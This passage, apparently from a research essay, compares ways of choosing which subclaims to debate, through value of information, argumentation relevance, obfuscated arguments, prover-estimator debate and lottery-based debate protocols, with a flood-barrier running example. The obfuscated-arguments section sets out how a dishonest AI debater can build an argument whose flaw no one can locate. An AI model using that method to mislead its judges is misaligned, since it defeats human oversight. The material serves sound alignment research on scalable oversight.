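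The limit fails if a subclaim also affects the decision in another way. Suppose that Alice's and Bob's figures for both the flood risk and the size of the wetland depend on one map of the river valley. If the map is accurate, Alice has an 80% chance of being right on each, and if it isn't, she has a 20% chance. The judge thinks there is a 50% chance that the map is accurate, and a hectare is worth $100,000. Settling the size of the wetland is now worth $0.88 million, because it gives evidence about the map's accuracy and therefore about the flood risk. Settling whether the map is accurate is worth $2.2 million. If the judge came across the map in the wetland dispute and assumed that settling its accuracy couldn't be worth more than settling that dispute, they would value it at less than half its worth. The correct limit is the value of settling both the flood risk and the size of the wetland,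 which is $5.04 million.

Shared evidence also makes a second debate less useful. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* reports that positive dependence between sources can sharply reduce the value of each additional one. If the debaters have argued over the map when debating the flood risk, the judge gains little by hearing the same argument again when they debate the wetland. A judge who values the branches separately would spend debate time on that argument twice.

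A claim can also affect the decision through a debater's reputation. If the judge catches Bob misquoting the rainfall records, the judge may trust him less about how much of the wetland the barrier would destroy, even though rainfall has nothing to do with that.

Poh and Horvitz also require that the decision itself not affect the facts in question. "How many people will move to the riverside?" fails this test if people are more likely to move there once the town has a barrier. The usual remedy, which they take from Howard, is to ask separately what would happen if the town builds and if it doesn't. The judge can then give each version a probability before the town decides. The town's figures for e and H are already in this form, since both describe what the barrier would do if built.

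### Choosing the order

The rule of always hearing the most valuable debate next also orders subclaims. For the flood risk's two subclaims at $100,000 a hectare, the storm debate comes first, because there is a 37.5% chance that the storm claim is false and the judge can stop there. Starting with the reservoir would give only a 20% chance of stopping after one debate.

Choosing the single best next step is called a greedy or myopic policy. Wang and Powell (2016), in *Finite-time Analysis for the Knowledge-Gradient Policy*, study it for problems such as picking the best of several materials with a limited number of laboratory tests. The policy is optimal by definition when only one test can be run, and it is guaranteed to find the best material as the number of tests grows without limit. In between, its performance depends on whether the value of each test shrinks as the results of other tests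 come in, a property called adaptive submodularity. Golovin and Krause (2010), in *Adaptive Submodularity*, proved that the greedy policy is competitive with the best possible policy when this property holds. Wang and Powell's version of this result guarantees more than 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best policy would achieve.

The condition often fails, however. Wang and Powell show that even in their standard setting, with independent bell-curve beliefs and noisy tests, some sets of results make a further test more valuable than it was before. They also report that the greedy policy is optimal with any number of tests if there are only two options. That result doesn't carry over to the town, which has only two options and still loses $800,000 by being greedy when it can debate only e and H. With bell-curve beliefs, every test has some chance of reversing the choice, but a debate between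 two fixed figures may have none.

Chen and Waggoner prove that for complements, any algorithm guaranteed to find a set of signals worth some fixed fraction of the best set, however small, must in the worst case evaluate a number of sets that grows exponentially with the number of signals. This holds even if the signals are independent coin tosses. Thirty claims can form more than a billion groups. The joint-value rule takes much less computation because it checks one proposed group, but it doesn't identify which group to check.

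Spreading effort evenly across claims can be a mistake. Frazier and Powell (2010) found in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information* that when someone has many identical alternatives to test, it is often better to ignore some and test the rest more thoroughly. Testing them all can leave each with too little testing to affect the choice, as with the three hurried debates. A judge with twenty equally promising claims might do best to debate only five, picked at random.

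*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) shows how far the greedy rule can be trusted. If one more step is worth its cost under the rule, the best possible plan would also continue, though perhaps with a different step. If no single step is worth its cost, the rule is to stop, which may be wrong, as it was for the judge with an accuracy of 0.7. Stopping is certain to be right only if the greedy rule would also stop after every sequence of results that could follow. That test fails at $140,000 a hectare when the flood risk is not up for debate. The greedy rule would stop at once, but if Bob won a debate on the barrier's effectiveness, a debate on the wetland would be worth up to $1.6 million. The judge should hear the barrier debate and go on to the wetland debate only if Bob wins.

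Hay and colleagues also show that which option to investigate first can depend on the value of another option that nobody disputes. In their example, the first option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 and the second 0.25 or 1.75, each at even odds, and a third has a known value. If the third is worth 0, learning the value of the first gains 0.25 and learning the value of the second gains nothing. If the third is worth 1, the gains are 0.25 and 0.375, so the second becomes the better one to investigate first. A town that discovered a cheap way to move houses off the riverside might therefore have to reorder its debates about the barrier, even if it had learned nothing new about floods.

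They also give a limit on the average number of steps in the best plan, which is the EVPI divided by the cost of a step. For the town at $100,000 a hectare, with debates at $500,000 each, the limit is $4.5 million / $0.5 million = 9 debates. Because the limit applies only to the average, an unlucky run of contradictory results can keep even the best plan going until the debates cost more than the decision is worth.

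### The value of a computation

Hay and colleagues wrote about computer programs that have to choose which calculations to do. A game-playing program, for example, can't examine every line of play, so it has to choose which ones to examine and when to stop and move. A judge's problem is similar, because both the program and the judge may already have all the relevant facts and lack only the time to work out what follows from them.

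Hay and colleagues trace the idea to 1968, when Matheson applied Howard's information value theory to computations and I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control the search in chess. Russell and Wefald developed it into a general theory around 1990. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), they defined the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision from doing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of all the computations involved. Assuming optimal continuation gives the first half of a complementary pair credit for what the second half might add, which an EVPPI does not. It also makes the value very hard to calculate, so Russell and Wefald used a version that looks only one step ahead. They tested their approach on the board game Othello, with results that Hay and colleagues call encouraging.

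Many Go programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out large numbers of partly random games from the current position and returns more often to the moves that have done well. Its standard rule for choosing the next move to try, UCT, comes from the mathematics of slot machines, where every pull costs money and a gambler should avoid machines that seem to pay badly. Hay and colleagues point out that a simulated game takes the same amount of computation whether the move is good or bad, so UCT tries moves that seem poor too rarely, and it gives the program no reason to stop searching. They replaced UCT with estimates of information value, and their program beat the standard rule at Go. *Static and Dynamic Values of Computation in MCTS* (2020) describes this as a simple change, applied only at the first move of the search, that brought significant improvements.

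Likewise, arguing for an option that looks bad takes no more effort than arguing for one that looks good, and if the council is leaning strongly towards the barrier, the most useful debate may be about a claim that favours leaving the river alone. Because the one-step rule is short-sighted, Hay and colleagues proposed a "blinkered" policy, which considers any number of further computations as long as they all concern the same option. A judge could similarly value a series of debates about the flood risk, and would then notice that two debates can be worth hearing when one alone is not. But this would still miss the value of debating the barrier's effectiveness and the wetland together, because it considers one claim at a time.

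### Relevance without probabilities

Researchers in computational argumentation have studied a similar problem without using probabilities or payoffs. They start from Dung's 1995 argumentation framework, which *Stability in Abstract Argumentation* (2020) defines as a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. Whether an argument is acceptable depends only on the pattern of attacks, not on the arguments' content, so an attacked argument can still be acceptable if another argument defeats its attacker.

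In an incomplete framework, some arguments or attacks are uncertain. An argument's status is stable if it stays the same however the uncertainties turn out. (In debate protocols, stability instead concerns how much small errors can shift an answer.) Odekerken, Borg and Bex asked which uncertainties are relevant, meaning that resolving them could help make the status stable. *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments* (2025) extends their question from one argument to a set of arguments, and adds a notion of strong relevance for uncertainties that must be resolved to reach stability.

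Suppose the argument for building the barrier faces one possible attack, that the barrier would destroy a rare habitat, and the attack faces a possible reply, that the habitat lies outside the site. If the reply certainly holds, the argument survives whether or not the habitat is rare, so its status is stable and the rarity is irrelevant. If both the attack and the reply are uncertain, both are relevant, but neither is strongly relevant, because the judge can make the status stable either by confirming the reply or by finding that the habitat isn't rare.

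This approach accounts for joint effects from the start. At $140,000 a hectare, with the flood risk at its average, the case for building fails only if Bob is right about both the barrier's effectiveness and the wetland. Confirming Alice's figure for either makes the conclusion stable, so both claims are relevant, although each has an EVPPI of zero. A claim that is irrelevant in this sense is safe to drop no matter what probabilities the judge assigns, which is a stronger assurance than any EVPPI provides.

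The drawback is that an argumentation framework treats each dispute as either relevant or not. If the flood risk is settled in Alice's favour at $300,000 a hectare, the other two disputes are both still relevant, because building would be worth −2 if Bob were right on both. Settling both is worth only $500,000, but debating both would cost $1 million. The framework can't show this because it includes neither the probability that Bob is right nor the amount the town would lose.

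## How debate protocols choose the subclaim to pursue

In existing debate protocols, either one of the debaters chooses the subclaim or it is picked at random. The aim is for the debate to end on an error if the argument contains one. Neither method is based on how much the claim matters to a decision.

### The opponent chooses

In Irving and colleagues' original design, Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and answers each of them, and Bob picks which one to pursue. Bob wins if he refutes any one of Alice's points, even if he ignores all the others. He therefore has no reason to attack a sound point, and if he is strong enough he goes straight to a false one.

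The halving that narrows a dispute about counting primes to a single number also works for a long simulation without randomness. If the simulation has a billion steps, Bob needs only thirty choices to reach one step that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues prove that if the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, a judge who can do only fast calculations will reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

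Alice has to fix her answers before Bob chooses, or she can adapt them to whichever branch he takes. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the honest debater won 88.9% of six-pixel games when the liar had to name a false digit at the start, but only 74.4% when the liar could change it during the game. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on debates between people, proposes a similar safeguard to stop AI debaters from changing what their statements mean. A copy of the debater would be saved whenever it makes a statement, and the opponent could later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which branch the debate took, so it can't choose a meaning to suit that branch.

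The rule that one flaw defeats an argument suits a proof better than a case built from several weak pieces of evidence, where one piece can fail without much harm. Irving and colleagues suggest that Alice should state how confident she is in each point, so that Bob can attack a weak point only if she has overstated her confidence in it. Barnes and Christiano found that some scoring rules then reward exaggeration. If Alice puts a claim at 99.99%, Bob puts it at the correct 98%, and the win goes to whoever was closer to the outcome, Alice wins 98% of the time. They switched to a scoring rule under which a debater does best on average by reporting the probability she actually believes.

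When the opponent can find the flaw, the judge has very little to read. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. If a circuit with s logic gates can compute the answer, log₂(s) + 3 bits are enough. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate, and her opponent, Bob, points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂(s) bits, then that gate's value and its two inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, that is 23 bits. The paper also proves that reading a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length is enough for a judge to decide essentially everything that efficient debate can decide. These results assume all-powerful debaters, so they measure the judge's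 work but not the work of finding the bad gate.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

A false subclaim can be hard to find. Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics problems with human debaters and judges, choosing judges who reasoned carefully but got at least one easy physics question wrong. They found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument that both debaters know is wrong, even though neither can find the mistake. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

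Their simplest example is a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. Fast tests can show that such a number isn't prime without revealing its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find the factors. Alice claims the number has no prime factors smaller than itself. She picks a number X and argues that there are none below X and none above it. Bob knows at least one of these subclaims is false, but if he could reliably pick a false one, he could factor the number. So he guesses, Alice splits the range he chose, and he guesses again. The debate almost certainly ends on a range that contains no factor, so Alice wins.

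Bob argues that a particular test shows the number to be composite and that the test is reliable. Alice can reply as he did to her, by saying that one of the steps must be wrong but she doesn't know which. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might still be able to tell who is right in this case, since factoring is obviously much harder than checking a proof about a test. They couldn't find a similar clue in their physics debates. The honest arguments were also long, with around thirty steps in trees that were less than half expanded. In one honest tree, the largest disagreement at the bottom was between about 100% and 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure to side with the honest debater.

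They describe how to build these arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a related statement A that sounds like something an honest debater would say and is about equally likely to be true or false. She argues that A is true and that A implies F. Because F is false, the second subclaim is false if A is true, and the first is false if A is false. Exactly one of them is therefore false, but nobody knows which. She can defend each subclaim in the same way, which gives four subclaims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024, and if Bob chooses branches at random, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of reaching the false one.

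One of their rules requires a debater to give up a small part of her score to choose the next branch. If neither debater is willing, the debate stops, and if both are, a random draw decides who chooses. If a random draw always decided, a dishonest debater could keep returning to the same question and the debate might never end. A debater who knew where the flaw was would gladly give up the points for a better chance of winning, much as the town would pay for a debate on the flood risk to make a better decision. With an obfuscated argument, neither debater knows of a branch worth giving up points to choose.

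Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can justify trust in an argument only if someone could find a flaw by picking branches at random. The argument must therefore be either small or robust enough to be wrong only if it contains many flaws. They believe many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither.

One alternative is to avoid choosing branches. In the protocol from *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), the debater with the correct answer can always earn more than her opponent without unlimited computing power. But she has to write out the full argument in steps a person could judge, and *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that this argument can be far too long to produce even when the AI system's own reasoning is short.

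### Pricing the subclaims

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues still split a claim into subclaims, but Bob no longer chooses which one to pursue. Bob, now the estimator, assigns a probability to each subclaim, and Alice, the prover, chooses one that she thinks he has got wrong.

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob gives the probability that the right answer is yes. Alice gets a small reward with a probability equal to the one he gave her answer.
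2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, about right or too low, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the answers to all the subclaims jointly, including how they depend on one another.
4. A trusted random draw picks one set of answers from Bob's probabilities, and the aggregator, the agreed rule that turns them into an answer to the larger claim, gives 1 for yes or 0 for no. If Alice said that Bob's earlier probability was too low, she receives the result minus that probability. If she said it was too high, she receives the reverse. Bob loses whatever she gains.
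5. Alice picks a subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat with Bob's probability for it. At the last level, the judge's ruling replaces the random draw.

Step 4 checks whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. On average, Alice earns the gap between Bob's old probability for the claim and the one his new probabilities imply, if she correctly named the direction of the gap.

For example, the claim that the flood risk is 0.6 requires both the storm claim and the reservoir claim to be true. Suppose they both are. Alice says yes, and Bob, who may be dishonest, gives a probability. With one level of subclaims, the rewards are at most 1/4 for the opening, 1/2 for the consistency check and 1 for the judge's ruling. The table shows Alice's average reward.

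| Bob's probabilities | Opening | Consistency check | Judge's ruling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the claim, 1 for both subclaims | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 for the claim, 1 for both subclaims | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.375 |
| 0.5 for the claim, 0.625 for storms, 0.8 for the reservoir | 0.125 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.5 |

Bob does best by telling the truth. If he understates the claim and then corrects himself, he fails the consistency check. If he stays consistent, as in the last row, he must understate at least one subclaim, and Alice pursues the one he understated most. Here that is the storm claim, which he understated by 0.375.

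The rewards double at each level because this claim can fail in two ways. In general they grow by a factor of ρ (rho), a measure of how unstable the argument is. An aggregator is ρ-stable at a claim if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the aggregator's answer is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε. An earlier preprint defined this condition using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version uses each subclaim's overall probability instead.

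Stability, meaning a small ρ, protects an honest Alice. Suppose her claim needs a hundred subclaims to hold, and all of them do. Bob can give each one a probability of 0.99 and add that exactly one is false. His numbers imply that her claim is certainly false, yet Alice can't find a subclaim where he is off by more than 0.01. For this argument ρ is 100. When ρ is small, a large error about the claim forces Bob into a fairly large error about some subclaim. The error still shrinks as the debate goes deeper, but the rewards grow to make up for it.

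Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results for a debate with d levels. If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is ρ-stable, honest play earns her at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power. And for any strategy Alice adopts, there is a Bob, needing only moderately more computing power than she does, who holds her average reward to

(share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

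where η is an error that Bob can shrink by computing more. Alice therefore earns the most by answering correctly. Her average reward also tells the developers whether training has worked, because it falls short of a known threshold if she hasn't learned to give correct and well-supported answers.

The second result holds even if Alice's argument is unstable and nobody can find its flaw. Say she claims that the large number is prime and divides the numbers up to its square root into ten ranges, one of which contains the smaller factor. Bob answers that her claim is false, that exactly one range contains a factor, and that each range has a 0.9 chance of containing none. These estimates are consistent with one another. If Alice picks a range and says 0.9 is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob only has to be honest about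 not knowing where the flaw is. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare him to a code reviewer who can't spot a bug but can tell where bugs are likely and ask for tests.

However, Bob's joint probabilities take a lot of computation. The number of times he must consult a copy of Alice grows with m × 2^(3m), where m is the number of subclaims at each level. That factor is 128 for two subclaims, about 164,000 for five, and almost 11 billion for ten, so the method suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time. The differences in reward are also small. With ρ = 4 and five levels, the difference between always being right and always being wrong is 1/4,096 of the largest reward in the game.

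A true claim can fail if Alice knows only unstable arguments for it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* treats this as a loss of usefulness, not safety, because the protocol returns no answer instead of a false one. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) objects that the game requires someone to observe a state of the world that is supposed to be unobserved. In the flood case, the judge could perhaps rule on the rainfall records but not on the true flood risk.

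### Drawing the subclaim by lot

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol in which Bob doesn't need to find the flaw or estimate any probabilities. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and answers each one, and she loses at once if the aggregator doesn't turn those answers into her claim. Bob then calculates how sensitive her argument is to mistakes, and he wins if the result exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise, he draws one subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on it. After d levels, the judge rules on the last subclaim.

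The calculation starts from the groups of subclaims that could overturn Alice's claim. A group B is sensitive if reversing her answers to every subclaim in B, and to no others, would reverse the aggregator's result. The measure is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from query complexity, the study of how many inputs an algorithm has to read. It is the largest total in this linear program:

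maximise Σ y_B over all sensitive groups B

subject to y_B ≥ 0, and for each subclaim i, the y_B of the groups containing i add up to at most 1

This amounts to counting the separate ways of overturning the claim, when groups that share a subclaim must also share its allowance of 1. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimum:

minimise Σ t_i over all subclaims i

subject to t_i ≥ 0, and for each sensitive group B, the t_i of the subclaims in B add up to at least 1

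In the dual, Bob gives each subclaim i a weight t_i, using as little total weight as he can while ensuring that every way of overturning the claim carries a weight of at least 1. He then draws subclaim i with probability t_i divided by the total weight.

If Alice's claim is false, correcting her wrong answers would reverse the aggregator's result, so the subclaims she answered wrongly form a sensitive group. Their combined weight is at least 1 out of a total of at most ρ. Bob therefore draws one of them with probability at least 1/ρ, even though he doesn't know which answers are false, and the debate continues on that subclaim. The same holds at each level, so over d levels Alice loses with probability at least ρ^(−d). Li and colleagues also prove that any other lottery would hit some sensitive group with probability at most 1/ρ, so no lottery can guarantee Bob a better chance at a single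 level.

They illustrate this with the claim that most papers in a field support some conclusion. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers support it, but most don't, she must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob draws from the two thirds, so he hits a false answer at least (1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4 of the time, and ρ is 4. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the conclusion, one misreported paper is enough to overturn it. Bob might have to check all 50, and ρ is 50. With a limit of 4, Alice loses this second debate even if her count is right, and would need a sturdier argument.

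Fractional block sensitivity is the same quantity as the ρ of stability, so the lottery works for the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate. But the lottery has stronger guarantees, which hold for each question and not just on average over many, as in prover-estimator debate. Bob's best strategy in the lottery is also the same whatever Alice does, while in prover-estimator debate his winning strategy depends on hers, so developers have to train him against her.

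Suppose each claim in an argument splits into 99 subclaims, through five levels, which gives about 9.5 billion claims at the bottom. If ρ is 4 throughout, one debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024, and about 2,400 debates are enough to catch it with a probability of 90%. The method can't be improved much. Li and colleagues prove that anyone who can only ask the judge for rulings, and can't look inside the judge's reasoning, needs at least (1 − 2δ) × ρ^d rulings to decide such a claim correctly with a probability of 1 − δ. For 90% reliability, that is about 819 rulings. This holds even if Bob is completely honest and helps the judge, and the checker can see the whole argument.

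Splitting a fragile argument into smaller steps doesn't help Alice. If she divides the search for a prime factor into a thousand ranges, ρ is 1,000 and Bob objects. Dividing it into two ranges lowers ρ to 2, but for a 2,048-bit number it then takes about a thousand halvings to narrow the search to a single number that the judge can check. A debate with five levels would end on a range still far too large for any judge to check.

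Barnes and Christiano thought that debate could be trusted only for arguments that a random search can check. The 2026 theorems replace the terms "small" and "robust" with the number ρ^d, and show that debate can't exceed this limit as long as people can only put questions to the judge.

### Subclaims of different weight

The aggregator can also contain value weights. Suppose the council assigns points to four possible benefits of the barrier: protecting homes (4), keeping the hospital road open (2), lowering insurance premiums (2) and providing a riverside walk (1). It will build if the benefits that turn out to be real add up to at least 6 points. Alice says that all four are real, which makes 9 points, so her case fails if the council rejects benefits worth 4 or more points.

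It therefore fails if the claim about homes is false, or if the claims about the road and the premiums are both false. Any other set of false claims that overturns it includes one of these. In the dual program, the homes claim must have a weight of 1, and the road and premium claims must have a combined weight of 1. The total is 2, so ρ = 2. Bob pursues the homes claim half the time and the road or premium claim the other half, for instance a quarter each. He never pursues the riverside walk, because no combination of the other benefits adds up to 5 points, so the walk's one point can't change the result.

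Whatever false answer Alice relies on, Bob has at least an even chance of drawing a subclaim that she got wrong. If he drew each of the four claims with equal probability, he would miss a false claim about homes three times out of four.

A small change in the council's threshold would make the walk a claim Bob might pursue again. If the barrier needed 7 points, losing 3 would defeat it, so losing any two of the road, the premiums and the walk would be enough. The dual program then gives the homes claim a weight of 1 and each of the others a weight of a half, so ρ is 2.5. Bob pursues the homes claim 40% of the time and each of the other three 20% of the time, even though the walk is worth half as many points as the road.

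Prover-estimator debate can pursue the walk at either threshold. Alice challenges the probability that Bob has got most wrong, so if all four benefits are real and he gives the walk 0.5 and the others 0.9, she will choose the walk. With a threshold of 6, the judge would then evaluate a claim that cannot affect the answer. Stability doesn't prevent this, because it limits how much small errors can add up but doesn't ensure that the chosen subclaim matters.

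### Comparison with the value of information

Li and colleagues' lottery can also decide which of the three flood disputes to pursue. Alice claims that the barrier is worth building and gives her figures for the flood risk p, the share of damage prevented e, and the wetland lost H. If one of her figures is false, Bob's figure for the same quantity is true. The aggregator checks whether the net benefit is positive at the council's weight. The last column gives the EVPPIs in millions of dollars.

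| Value of a hectare | Alice's case fails if these are false | ρ | Chance of pursuing p, e, H | EVPPI of p, e, H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | p | 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 4.5, 0, 0 |
| $300,000 | p, or both e and H | 2 | 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | 6.5, 0.5, 3 |
| $700,000 | p, or H | 2 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0, 0, 0 |

At $100,000 a hectare, both methods choose only the flood risk. At $300,000, their choices start to differ. The linear program requires e and H together to get half of the draws but allows any split between them, although settling H is worth six times as much as settling e.

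EVPPI and the lottery disagree completely at $700,000. The judge initially expects the barrier to lose $23 million, and no single finding would make it look worth building, so every EVPPI is zero. The lottery ignores the judge's starting beliefs. Alice has made three claims, her case fails if the flood risk or the wetland figure is wrong, and Bob checks one or the other. Neither method is mistaken, because EVPPI measures how much settling a fact would add to the town's decision, while the lottery tests whether Alice's argument is false.

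Because the lottery ignores probabilities, it can send the judge to claims that are almost certainly true. Suppose the judge is 99.9% sure that the barrier would protect homes, but thinks the claims about the hospital road and insurance premiums are each 50% likely to be true. Settling the homes claim has a one in a thousand chance of overturning Alice's case, while there is a one in four chance that the road and premium claims are both false. Bob still uses half of his draws on the homes claim. The lottery also ignores the stakes, so he would do the same if the barrier cost $20,000 instead of $20 million.

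The lottery wastes some checks on claims that seem certain, but it protects against a dishonest Alice. The judge's 99.9% may come partly from her. If the judge always skipped claims that seemed certain, she could put her one false answer in the claim the judge trusts most, and nobody would check it. Under the lottery, she is no less likely to be caught there than anywhere else. Ranking claims by EVPPI is more efficient if the judge's probabilities are honest and roughly right, but it loses its justification if Alice can influence them.

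The two methods also treat the judge's mistakes differently. The value of a fallible debate depends on how often the judge is right, whereas Li and colleagues and Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the correct answer to the smallest claims as whatever the judge would rule. If those rulings are sometimes wrong, ρ limits how much the errors grow, but an error rate of ε at the bottom can still become as much as ρ^d × ε at the top over d levels. With ρ = 4 and five levels, one wrong ruling in ten thousand could mean a wrong answer about 10% of the time. That is the worst case, in which the judge's errors fall together in the most damaging pattern. Independent errors would mostly cancel out in a large majority vote. But some judges are only 70% to 80% accurate on controversial claims, which is a far higher error rate than one in ten thousand.

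### Evidence outside the theorems

These guarantees are theorems about idealised debaters, and neither team ran experiments on its protocol. For anyone who wants to run them, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest giving the two debaters different jobs, having both models estimate how likely each step of an argument is to be true, and updating Bob several times for each update to Alice so that she always trains against a strong opponent.

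Li and colleagues cite large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism, but they don't suggest that it uses a lottery or prices. Barnes and Christiano's physics debates are the most direct evidence on choosing branches, and they count against leaving the choice to the opponent. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a dishonest debater could build an argument that looked no different from an honest one for every problem they had studied. They did not systematically test whether other experts could find the flaws, and Barnes later said she would be excited for someone to do so. None of this work measured whether judges reach better verdicts under some ways of choosing subclaims than others.

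## Whether people and language models can find the claims that matter

Every method for ranking claims needs a list to start from. In the flood barrier example, the list came from the formula for net benefit, which contains three disputed facts. For most decisions somebody has to write the list, and a claim left off it can't be ranked. Researchers have tested how well people and language models write such lists, mostly by asking them for questions whose answers would change a forecast. But the questions that would change a forecast most aren't always the ones that could change a decision.

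### Moving a belief and changing a choice

Shannon's information theory measures uncertainty by entropy. For a claim with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H(p) = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is 1 at p = 0.5 and falls to 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. The entropy reduction from settling another claim is the current entropy minus the average entropy afterwards.

Suppose someone should act if an event's probability is above 0.5 and do nothing otherwise. She puts the probability at 0.80, and settling a certain claim would move it to 0.65 or 0.95 with equal odds. That would lower the entropy from 0.722 bits to an average of 0.610, a drop of 0.11 bits, but she should act either way. Now suppose she starts at 0.52, and settling a different claim would move her to 0.48 or 0.56 with equal odds. That would lower the entropy by only 0.005 bits on average, but at 0.48 she should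 no longer act. Ranking by entropy reduction would score the first claim about 24 times as high as the second, even though settling the first could not change her decision.

In the flood barrier example, if the judge starts at even odds on the flood risk, a debate with an accuracy of 0.7 carries 0.12 bits but is worth nothing, because its accuracy is below break-even. If the judge starts at the point of indifference, a debate with an accuracy of 0.51 carries about 0.0002 bits but is worth about $130,000.

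Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, call a measure of information valid if it matches the value of news in at least one decision problem. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it has three properties: news never carries a negative amount of information, news that leaves beliefs unchanged carries none, and the total amount of information in several pieces of news doesn't depend, on average, on the order in which someone reads them.

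The plain distance between a judge's old and new beliefs is a flawed measure because the total depends on the order in which evidence is presented. Suppose a judge gives a claim a probability of 0.5. Alice has weak evidence that would move the judge to 0.25 or 0.75, and conclusive evidence that would move the judge to 0 or 1. If she presents the conclusive evidence first, the judge's belief moves by 0.5 and the weak evidence then adds nothing. If she presents the weak evidence first, the belief moves by 0.25 and then by another 0.375 on average, for a total of 0.625. Squared distances add up to 0.25 on average in either order. Frankel and Kamenica also show that valid measures are the only reward schemes that never reward someone for delaying information, so a debater rewarded by plain distance would benefit from holding back her best evidence.

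Entropy reduction is a valid measure of what news is worth to a forecaster who must report a probability and is scored by the logarithm of the probability she gave to whatever happens. Any shift in her belief changes her best report, so any shift is worth something to her. A town that can only build or not build benefits only from news that changes its choice. For a choice between two actions with a cutoff r, Frankel and Kamenica show that news moving a belief from q to p is worth |p − r|, scaled by the stakes, if r lies between q and p, and nothing otherwise. With a cutoff of 0.5, moving from 0.49 to 0.9 is worth 0.4, while moving from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing.

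In the flood case, the cutoff is a credence of 0.719 that Bob is right about the flood risk, and the scale is $32 million, the difference between gaining $23 million and losing $9 million. Learning that Bob is right raises the judge's credence from 0.5 to 1, which is worth $32 million × (1 − 0.719) = $9 million. The judge gives this a 50% chance of happening, so the EVPPI is $4.5 million.

Belief shift is still a sensible measure for someone who doesn't know the cutoff. If a claim informs many people whose cutoffs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average value of moving their belief from q to p is (p − q)² / 2. On that measure, the claim that moves a belief from 0.80 to 0.65 or 0.95 is worth fourteen times as much as the one that moves it from 0.52 to 0.48 or 0.56. A council that hasn't yet stated how much it values the wetland doesn't know its cutoff either. Once it states that value,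 it has no reason to keep using belief shift, which is a cruder measure.

### Questions scored by a prediction market

In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models find cruxes, meaning questions whose answers move beliefs. They took 293 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a betting site where the price of a bet serves as a probability. For each question, they picked a period of up to 30 days while betting was open. They gave eight language models the same news articles, ten at most, from before the period began, and asked each model for one crux that would resolve within it. Another model then searched the news to decide whether and when each crux had resolved, and agreed with human checkers 92.6% of the time.

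The score depends on how much the market price moved around that moment. If the average price over the previous 24 hours was p and the average over the next 24 was p′, the score is

p′ × log₂(p′ / p) + (1 − p′) × log₂((1 − p′) / (1 − p))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which pairs with entropy as squared distance pairs with variance. Dai and colleagues needed it because the market shows only the price after the crux resolved as it did, not what the price would have been if it had resolved the other way. In the example that starts at 0.80, the score is 0.088 if the belief falls to 0.65 and 0.136 if it rises to 0.95. The average is 0.11, which equals the entropy reduction. Averaging scores over many questions therefore estimates the average entropy reduction of a model's cruxes, although a single score does not give the entropy reduction of its own crux. Dai and colleagues call the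 result "value of information", but it measures belief shift and involves no decision.

The last column of the table shows how far a belief would have to move from 0.5 to produce each score.

| Source of the crux | Average score, bits | Equivalent shift from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.016 | 7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.014 | 7 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.013 | 7 points |
| Five weaker models | 0.009 to 0.012 | 6 points |
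| A random moment in the period | 0.007 | 5 points |
| The best moment, chosen in hindsight | 0.129 | 21 points |

Only the top three models did significantly better than random timing, and Dai and colleagues did not correct for making eight comparisons. No model could reach the hindsight figure, because many of the largest price moves come from events nobody could foresee. Even so, the best model gained only 0.009 bits over picking a moment at random.

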